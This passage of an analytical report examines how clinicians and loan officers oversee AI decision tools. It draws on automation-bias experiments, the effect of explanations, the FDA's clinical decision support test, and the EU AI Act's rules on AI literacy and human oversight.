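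There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's number when they were in a hurry. But a countdown only crudely imitates a pathologist's working day, when the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

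Rates of 7%, 35% and 80% sound like measurements of the same thing in more and less gullible doctors. Mostly they are different fractions:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right judgments that became wrong after wrong advice | All 560 estimates with AI | 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right answers given up after wrong advice | The 48 right answers that met wrong advice | 35% |
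| Chanda and colleagues, recalculated | The same 17 answers | All 736 decisions | 2% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced group | Wrong ratings | All ratings made with a wrong suggestion | 80% |

The 35% figure for skin disease falls to 2% when measured the same way as the 7% figure for pathology. The 80% figure for mammography includes radiologists who would have been wrong anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images, has a similar problem because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

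The set-ups also differ, in that the 46 physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, whereas the mammography readers had the suggestion from the start. Almost a third of the later mammography suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment shows what effect wrong advice can have but not how often it would have that effect in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews this literature and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right, though the studies point fairly consistently towards harm, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

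There is also good evidence of under-reliance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who reported that an AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at ranking chest X-rays by risk, yet giving the radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average. He reported that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A hospital that knew only about the mammography experiment might train its radiologists to be more sceptical, which in this case would have made this problem worse.

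### Why vigilance falls as systems improve

The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer errors its reviewers see. A reviewer who sees errors every day, because one output in ten is wrong, learns to recognize them, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, she may go weeks without seeing one and start to check less carefully. The remaining errors are also likely to be the convincing ones, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

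People have limited attention and direct it to where they expect to find something. In an eye-tracking experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This is a problem for any clinic that expects radiologists to find what the software overlooked, because they look less at areas the software hasn't marked.

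Staff also get little reward for checking, because a careful check that finds no error looks the same in the records as a careless click, except that it took longer. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying too heavily on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe, and recommend designing systems to support that vigilance.

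An example with invented rates shows how this affects errors. Suppose a bank uses software to read applicants' incomes from their payslips, and a clerk checks 10,000 readings. The clerk catches 80% of the old software's errors. The bank then buys software that makes a fifth as many errors, and the clerk, who now rarely finds one, catches only 40%. With either version, he also wrongly changes 1% of the correct readings. The same arithmetic applies to any reviewer.

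| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors the clerk catches | 800 | 80 |
| Errors that pass him | 200 | 120 |
| Right readings he makes wrong | 90 | 98 |
| Wrong readings after the check | 290 | 218 |
| Wrong readings without any check | 1,000 | 200 |

The software now makes a fifth as many errors, but the number the clerk misses has fallen by only 40%. His check used to remove most of the errors, and now it adds a few. At one minute per payslip, he used to find an error every 12.5 minutes and now finds one about every two hours.

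If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that he wrongly changes, a review reduces the number of errors only when:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

To be useful, the clerk had to catch 9% of errors with the old software, but he has to catch 49% with the new software. As *e* shrinks, the left side shrinks too, while the right side barely changes, so a reviewer has to become more careful even though he has less reason to be.

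The formula counts all errors equally, though some are more serious than others. A reviewer who introduces ten trivial mistakes and prevents one fatal overdose is worth having. But a hospital or bank that justifies review this way should check that the reviewer catches the serious errors.

Records from a hospital system are consistent with falling vigilance but don't prove it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after the hospitals introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. The researchers cannot tell which, because for most patients they don't know whether there was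 a clot.

A manager would also struggle to tell from override rates alone whether staff are relying on an AI tool appropriately. A falling rate could mean that staff are rejecting fewer correct alerts or that they are catching fewer of the tool's errors. Some radiologists rejected half of their tool's alerts and others almost none, even after years of use. They can't all have been relying on it appropriately, but their individual rates don't show which of them were.

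### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

Most trials of medical AI compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't, which shows whether the AI helps the clinician. Researchers also have to score the AI alone to find out what the clinician adds.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) gives all three scores for two trials by Goh and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and one by McDuff and colleagues (2025). *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth trial. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a fifth, which allows the same comparison. The CORA study does too.

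| Study | Task | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | Diagnosis, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025) | Treatment and next steps, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Right diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnosis, six written cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
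| Chanda and colleagues | Skin disease questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Treatment in complex sepsis cases | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

In the first five rows, the clinician added nothing to the AI's score. In the 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use it well, so Everett and colleagues built a version designed to work with clinicians. It analyzed each case, showed its analysis beside the clinician's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians who tested this version did much better than with conventional resources, and came close to the AI's score but did not exceed it.

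Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall, and those who formed their own view first scored 82%, a gap that could be chance. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so it does not show that the order is irrelevant. The difference between clinicians with AI and AI alone was also not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from just 30 responses, and the trial does not show that the two are equally good.

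The average also hides some harm. Among clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital would want to know why scores fell in those 12 cases and whether any of the changed answers would have injured a patient.

These trials are not good evidence that hospitals can do without clinicians. Nearly all of the cases were written summaries, for which somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to record. Everett and colleagues point out that this format may favour language models, which learn from many similar texts. A model that does well on a tidy summary might do much worse with a confused patient who leaves out the important symptom. The clinicians were also using the AI to help answer test cases, which is a different job from monitoring a system in use for malfunctions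 or for patients it was never meant for.

Several newer studies come closer to practice, but none compares clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* includes an experiment with 76 real emergency department cases, in which OpenAI's o1 model reached an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% at triage, against 55.3% for physicians. The experiment did not include physicians working with o1. Sánchez reports that in the large Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. That is strong evidence for the combination, but the trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

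Better decisions may not lead to better health, either. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone will probably soon take histories, diagnose, choose tests, prescribe and manage chronic disease better than doctors who use AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all of their evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care. In reply to one common objection, Emanuel and his co-authors point out that the models in these studies are already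 out of date, so the published scores underestimate what AI can do.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, responded that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. Whyte may well be right about what patients want, but that does not show that a doctor's review makes the diagnosis more accurate. The evidence so far favours Emanuel on written diagnostic cases, but neither side has the trial it needs to support its position on the care of real patients.

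### Where a person's judgment improves the result

The sepsis row of the table is the exception. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians six complicated cases and asked how much fluid and blood pressure medication each patient should get. A panel of five experts had graded every possible treatment in advance. The AI's recommendation was among the best options only 31.8% of the time, but physicians who saw it chose one of the best options 56.3% of the time, far more often than if they had always followed it. They also scored higher than physicians without advice (47.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

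They managed this largely by adjusting the advice. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same drug with a little less fluid, and these nearby choices were usually much better than more distant ones. A few wrote that disagreeing with the AI had made them think harder about the patient. An override can be a small correction, and software that offers only "accept" and "reject" makes such corrections harder. The two reliance rates also measure these decisions poorly, because they count only whether a person keeps an answer or switches.

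The researchers had chosen the kind of case in which they already knew the AI was weak. Across 6,928 earlier patients, its recommendations had looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but not in the complex cases. This fits a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

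A hospital or bank therefore first needs to find out whether staff or the system is better at the task, by scoring each without the other. The answer can differ between types of case. A sepsis team might do well to follow the system's recommendation for a routine patient but start from its own judgment when the patient has three other illnesses.

A specific reason, such as a fact the system lacks, is a much better ground for overriding an AI than a general feeling of doubt. A radiologist may know, for example, that the patient moved during the scan. If a clinician has no such reason and the system outperforms her on similar cases, she is more likely than the system to be wrong when they disagree, as the physicians were when they saw no support in CORA's citations.

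An AI's agreement also deserves some caution. Everett and colleagues found that the clinician's three diagnoses all appeared in the AI's list in 48% of sampled cases when the AI saw them before giving its own, and in 3% when it did not. They influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to work independently. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may get a yes that tells her almost nothing new. She would learn more by leaving her own diagnosis out of the question.

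Rajpurkar proposes dividing cases between the AI and clinicians instead of having people review all of them. The AI would read the scans it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure themselves. In his team's research, advice helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice did harm. This division would save clinicians' attention for the cases where it is most useful. But nobody would look at the scans on which the AI was confident but wrong, so a hospital that adopted the proposal would need to have radiologists read a random sample of all the scans the AI was confident about, without seeing its answers.

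## Whether staff need to know how a system reaches its answer

A radiologist can often decide sensibly whether to override an AI without knowing how it works, as long as she knows how often it is right in similar cases. Many clinicians and regulators also want an explanation, meaning information, shown with the output, about the factors, sources or reasoning behind it. The debate often confuses three things. Knowing that a system is reliable means knowing its error rates on similar cases. Knowing why it gave an output means knowing what in this person's data led to it. Being able to check an output means having a way to find out whether it is right without relying on the system.

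Staff may know how reliable a system is, how it reaches its answers, or whether a particular answer is right, and they can know any one of these without the others. A doctor relies on a laboratory's potassium results because the analyser has a good record, though she may not know how it works. A loan officer with a points-based scorecard can add up the points himself and see exactly why an applicant scored 390, but the scorecard may still be a poor guide to whether she will repay. If software warns that a patient already takes the drug a doctor has just prescribed, the doctor can check the warning against the medication list, whatever the software's error rate.

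### The argument for explanations

The usual argument is that clinicians need to know a system's reasons because they are responsible for their decisions and can't judge advice they don't understand. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

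Clinicians are responsible for their decisions, but that alone doesn't determine what they have to know. A doctor is responsible for decisions based on blood tests even if she couldn't describe their chemistry. Her job is to order the right test, know how often it is wrong, and notice when a result doesn't fit the patient. Blackman and Veerapen compare AI with clinical practice guidelines and conclude that a doctor can use an unexplained output and still be diligent. They also object that many arguments for explanations assume the doctor relies on the AI alone.

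Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, bases the doctor's duty to explain on what the patient needs. A patient may refuse to believe a frightening diagnosis, or give up an unpleasant treatment, if the doctor can't explain the reasons for it. This is a good argument that the doctor should have reasons, but they don't have to be the AI's reasons. If an AI flags a tumour and a biopsy confirms it, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the biopsy. Chan accepts this use of AI and compares it to using a spellchecker when the writer can see that the correction is right.

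People can judge advice by its record even when they can't follow its reasoning, so the second premise, that they can't, is too strong. But a record describes a group of cases and can't show whether the advice about a particular patient is right. This problem is most acute when the clinician and the system disagree, because a clinician who has only their two track records can only side with whichever is right more often. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that clinicians particularly want an explanation when they disagree with the system.

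A clinician sometimes needs to know more about a case, but a second blood sample or a colleague's reading may help her more than the system's reasons for its answer. Those reasons matter most when no such check exists or it would take too long.

### London's reply and the answers to it

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to a standard of explanation that medicine has never met. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* confirms that seven decades of intensive research have still not explained how lithium steadies mood. Doctors use such drugs because they demonstrably work. By contrast, trusting plausible explanations has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning,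 until trials showed that the theory was false. London would therefore have regulators restrict each AI system to tasks on which it has been thoroughly tested, and would not give up accuracy for a model that people can understand.

One answer is that a drug trial's results carry over to new hospitals better than an AI model's test results do. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied across hospitals. This is a sound objection to relying on someone else's validation, but it is a stronger argument for testing the system locally than for explaining each output.

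Chan answers that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows why she chose it for this patient, and would hesitate if the trials had included few people like him. With an opaque AI, she doesn't know which factors led to its recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can likewise compare the patient with the people in the AI's training data. She can do this only if the provider discloses who they were, and the comparison won't reveal whether the model has given a factor the wrong weight in a patient who looks typical.

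*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a doctor who uses a model's estimate of the risk of death to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. In the model's training data, patients with asthma were less likely to die, but only because hospitals had given them intensive care. The model therefore gives asthmatic patients lower risk scores. A doctor who sees only a low score may send an asthmatic patient home, but seeing that asthma lowered the score would give her an obvious reason not to.

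London responds that the model in this example correctly estimated the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who needed care. He is right, and a doctor who asked what the score estimated might have avoided the mistake. But someone has to think to ask, and seeing the odd weight on asthma would prompt the question. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) makes the broader point that opaque models fail silently in new populations, so staff may not notice until patients come to harm.

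London's case also depends on whether understandable models are less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen argue that the best understandable model for a task can't be more accurate than the best model overall, because understandable models are a subset of all possible models. That is true, but a hospital chooses from a few products, and the one its staff can follow may be the most accurate on its patients.

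*“Just” accuracy?* raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly validated system. It argues that fairness requires explanations when a hospital uses AI to allocate scarce care. A patient who doesn't receive that care can reasonably ask why, as can a refused loan applicant, and the system's high accuracy doesn't explain the decision.

London's argument relies on thorough validation, so it is weaker for banks, which can't fully measure how often their refusals are wrong. An officer who reviews refusals has less evidence of how accurate the system has been, so the reasons for a particular refusal are more useful to her.

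### The explanations that staff see

Staff mostly meet four kinds of explanation:

| Method | What staff see | How the software produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that most affected the output | It estimates how much each part of the image contributed | It shows where but not what: colour over the heart could reflect the heart's size or a pacemaker |
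| Feature weights | A list of inputs, with the amount by which each raised or lowered the score | It compares the person's data with a baseline, such as the average applicant | A different baseline can give different weights |
| Reason codes | Standard phrases, such as "high use of existing credit" | It ranks the inputs that lowered the score most and prints a phrase for each of the top few | The ranking has the same weakness as feature weights, and the phrase may be vague |
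| Written rationale | A paragraph of reasons | A language model generates it | It can be convincing without describing anything that affected the output |

A simple scorecard is made up of its points, so listing them explains the score completely and accurately. Developers could also describe every calculation in a large neural network, but it has so many parts that nobody could follow the description, so the software shows a simplified account. This account can be wrong about the case at hand. In a passage that Chan quotes, London warns that the link between the highlighted features and the output can be "both indirect and fragile", and that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can alter the weights considerably.

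Even an exact calculation can support different reasons. Suppose a bank computes a score as

score = 500 + 10 × (years in current job) − 200 × (share of credit limit used).

An applicant who has been in her job for one year and uses 60% of her credit limit scores 390. The average applicant has eight years in the job and uses 40% of the limit. The average first-time borrower has three years in the job and also uses 40%.

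| Compared with | Effect of time in job | Effect of credit use | Total difference | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (score 500) | −70 | −40 | −110 | Short time in job |
| Average first-time borrower (score 450) | −20 | −40 | −60 | High use of credit |

Both rows are correct, but a loan officer who sees only "short time in job" may spend ten minutes on the applicant's employment history and none on her credit cards, because of a choice of baseline that nobody told him about.

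Staff can also mistake a correlation for a cause. *To explain or not to explain?* warns clinicians about this. In the pneumonia example, a doctor who saw the weight on asthma and concluded that asthma protects people would be worse off than if they had not seen it.

### Experiments on whether explanations help

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed each patient. The AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The researchers randomly assigned half the clinicians to see heat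 maps of the chest X-rays as well.

Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how much the models changed that figure. Its result for biased models with heat maps comes from Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

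| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians had lost to the biased models, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that the maps did not significantly protect clinicians from wrong advice. The maps helped little even though they correctly highlighted the models' flaws. When a model used age as a shortcut, its map highlighted low bone density, and when a model predicted heart failure in overweight patients, its map highlighted body fat. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation conveys as well as the explanation itself. For example, a clinician could easily mistake a patch of colour over the ribs for one over the lung behind them.

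Other image studies found little benefit from explanations even when nobody had tampered with the AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations again brought no significant improvement. The explanations did increase clinicians' trust and confidence, but a clinician who is more confident and no more accurate may be harder to correct.

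For some tasks, information about an AI's reliability may help staff as much as the reasons for its answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study in which 121 participants received an AI's advice with either its performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or example cases. Average sensitivity was between 60% and 62% across the groups, compared with 10% when participants used a conventional prediction rule.

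Written reasoning has worked better in at least one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list gave no significant benefit.

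When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five possible diagnoses still gave that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning did so in about 30% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped radiologists notice errors, while naming five options made the list look complete.

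The results support the warning about lists more strongly than the praise for reasoning. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases, so seeing the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced reasoning (80% of cases, against 75%). Reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect. Each group had only 23 to 30 people, and the 30% figure is based on four cases.

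Evidence from lending is scarcer, though it includes a field experiment that disclosed a credit model's rationale.

### The FDA's independent-review test

US law makes checkability a condition for escaping regulation. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it reissued on 29 January. The software must meet four criteria:

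1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. In effect, the law lets a professional's own check replace the regulator's. Software that reads medical images can't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are, because it fails the first criterion.

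To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, on what data and with what results. Most of this information is about reliability. The FDA's last recommendation is that the output for each patient include relevant facts about that patient and anything unknown, such as a missing test result.

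One FDA example that passes is software that lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines. It shows how the patient's data match the criteria for each treatment and whether any expected data are missing, so a doctor can check the recommendation against the guideline and the record. One example that fails is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites but doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its data or the main variables behind each recommendation.

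Whether staff can check a system's reasoning also depends on how much time they have. The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice and because automation bias increases under pressure. It therefore treats a sepsis alarm as a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion as well, but now considers it only under the fourth. That seems the right place for it, since staff can't use an explanation to check an output if they don't have time to read it.

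However, the test is based on what the developer intends and discloses, and the FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A developer could follow every recommendation without finding out whether doctors catch any errors. The passing examples also assume that the professional will have enough time and training. That assumption is false if a hospital allows her only one minute per patient, even if the software is unchanged.

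### What this means for language models

The FDA has no separate test for language models. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) interprets the agency's guidance as applying the same test to generative AI as to a statistical model, which is whether a clinician can independently assess the basis of its output.

A general-purpose chatbot that answers without consulting documents will struggle to pass, because nobody can trace its answer to sources and its developer can't report test results for every question a doctor might type. A tool that retrieves a dated guideline and compares it with the patient's record comes closer, but it may cite a real source that doesn't support its answer, as happened with CORA.

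A doctor should not read a model's written rationale as a record of how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that such explanations can misrepresent that process, and AHRQ warns that clinicians may over-trust polished and plausible output.

A doctor can still use a language model's rationale as an argument without knowing how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model attributes a patient's confusion to a new drug and gives as its reason that his sodium fell from 138 to 121 after he started taking it. The doctor can look up both results and the date of the prescription. If his sodium was already 121 the week before he started the drug, the argument is wrong, however the model arrived at it. If the facts are correct and she knows that the drug can lower sodium, she has grounds for the diagnosis that don't depend on trusting the model. But the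 rationale may leave out important evidence, such as a head injury recorded two pages earlier, and checking each of its statements won't reveal the omission.

### Explanations that expose a fault

An explanation is most useful for oversight when it includes a specific claim that staff can check and that would change their decision if it were false. A loan officer can check "three missed payments in March" against the bank statements and may find that the money left the account on time, but "low financial stability" gives the officer nothing specific to check. In a clinic, a risk score could appear next to the readings that raised it most. A nurse who sees a temperature of 30.1°C beside the score of a patient who is sitting up and chatting will suspect the thermometer.

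This kind of explanation helps staff catch false alarms more than missed cases. An image-reading system that misses a tumour has nothing to outline, and a credit model that approves a bad loan may give the officer no reasons. Showing the main inputs for low scores as well as high ones would help a little, but staff would still need to read some cases unaided.

A hospital or bank can test an explanation before relying on it, much as Jabbour and colleagues did. It can plant realistic faults in a set of past cases, show the explanations to a random half of the staff, and count how many faults each half catches. It should also count how many correct outputs each half rejects, because staff will also catch more faults if the explanation merely makes them suspicious.

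## Training staff and keeping their own skill

A hospital or bank that finds its staff missing a system's errors may well send them on a course. The course could teach general AI literacy, meaning knowledge that applies to many systems, such as the fact that language models can invent sources. It could teach them about one system, such as what its score estimates and how often its alarms are right in their hospital. Or it could have them practise catching errors on cases where the system is sometimes wrong, and then show them what they missed.

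A loan officer can easily have general AI literacy without knowing the limits of his bank's credit model or remembering them when they matter. He may have passed an online course on machine learning without ever learning that the bank built its model on data from salaried employees. Even if he knows this, he may not think of it when he reviews a self-employed plumber's application, his eightieth file of the day.

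*From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinicians' AI skills into three tiers: checking a model's individual outputs at the entry level, interpreting figures such as sensitivity and specificity in the middle, and governance at the top. A nurse who responds to alarms needs the middle-tier skills from her first day, although the order may be sensible for a curriculum.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 34% of financial firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they only partly understood it, mainly because they used models bought from other companies. Most hospital representatives in the EU study mentioned earlier didn't feel prepared for the AI Act. Both surveys questioned organisations, so they don't show what individual nurses and loan officers know, and a firm that claims complete understanding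 may be mistaken.

### A trial with physicians who had taken a course

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of automation bias. The participants, 44 physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

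Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

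Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the advice given to the second group was sound, so the loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than the average loss.

However, automation bias may not explain all of that loss. A physician who noticed a planted error still had to solve the case by herself, while physicians in the other group had a correct recommendation on the screen. The gap therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the help that good advice would have given. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

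The trial also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it can't show that training is ineffective. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points. An earlier trial with 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doesn't answer the question either, because all of them had taken the training too.

The trial shows that a course certificate cannot be taken as evidence that someone will catch errors. These physicians had spent 20 hours on the subject, far more than most hospitals or banks could give every employee, and planted errors still misled them.

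### Article 4 after the July 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces in *AI literacy*, organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

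The duty applies to every AI system, including ordinary chatbots, and to contractors as well as employees. Organisations must consider what their staff already know, and where and on whom they will use the system. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply.

The regulator interprets Article 4 as not requiring a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. But it recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

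There is a reasonable case for the change. No bank can guarantee what its employees know, and the word "sufficient" was a vague target. A receptionist who uses a chatbot to draft emails needs to know much less than a radiologist does, and a small clinic can't run a training department. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomes the new version as pragmatic and is pleased that the article survived. It offers courses that help organisations comply, so it has an interest in the duty continuing.

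The argument against this change is that Article 4 no longer mentions a result, so an organisation can comply without finding out whether its staff have learned anything. A bank that emails its loan officers a link to a half-hour video has arguably taken a measure. Article 26 will require more of those who oversee high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed it, and it will never apply to a chatbot outside the high-risk class. For now, Article 4 is the Act's main rule on what staff should know.

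The objection seems stronger than the defence. The old text didn't require a guarantee either, only an organisation's best efforts. Lawmakers could have dropped the word "sufficient" and required organisations to check whether their training works. The German regulator recommends regular evaluation, but only as guidance.

### Whether a law can require awareness of a bias

Article 14 goes further than general literacy by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt it will be easy to enforce.

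One difficulty is that the duty falls only on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour and influences how tired she is by the end of a shift, and both affect how readily she accepts the software's suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should oblige deployers such as hospitals to act too, because an overseer who doesn't know about automation bias lacks the necessary competence. That is a plausible reading, though the article doesn't mention the bias.

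Proving over-reliance is even harder. If a radiologist accepts a wrong all-clear from the software and the patient sues, that one mistake can't show that she relied on the software too much, because careful radiologists miss tumours too. A court would need to see many of her decisions, or have an expert examine the records for signs of inattention, such as reports signed a few seconds after each image opened.

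Someone also has to know what the right decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of a system that selects job candidates considers a selection unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer looks at the candidates and decides that the selection was fair. She may have deferred to the system or judged well, and the provider's threshold isn't enough to tell which.

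Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't satisfy the rule with only a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make it so. But they also warn that stronger warnings could lead staff to reject correct outputs, and some of the resulting harm would fall on the people affected by those decisions.

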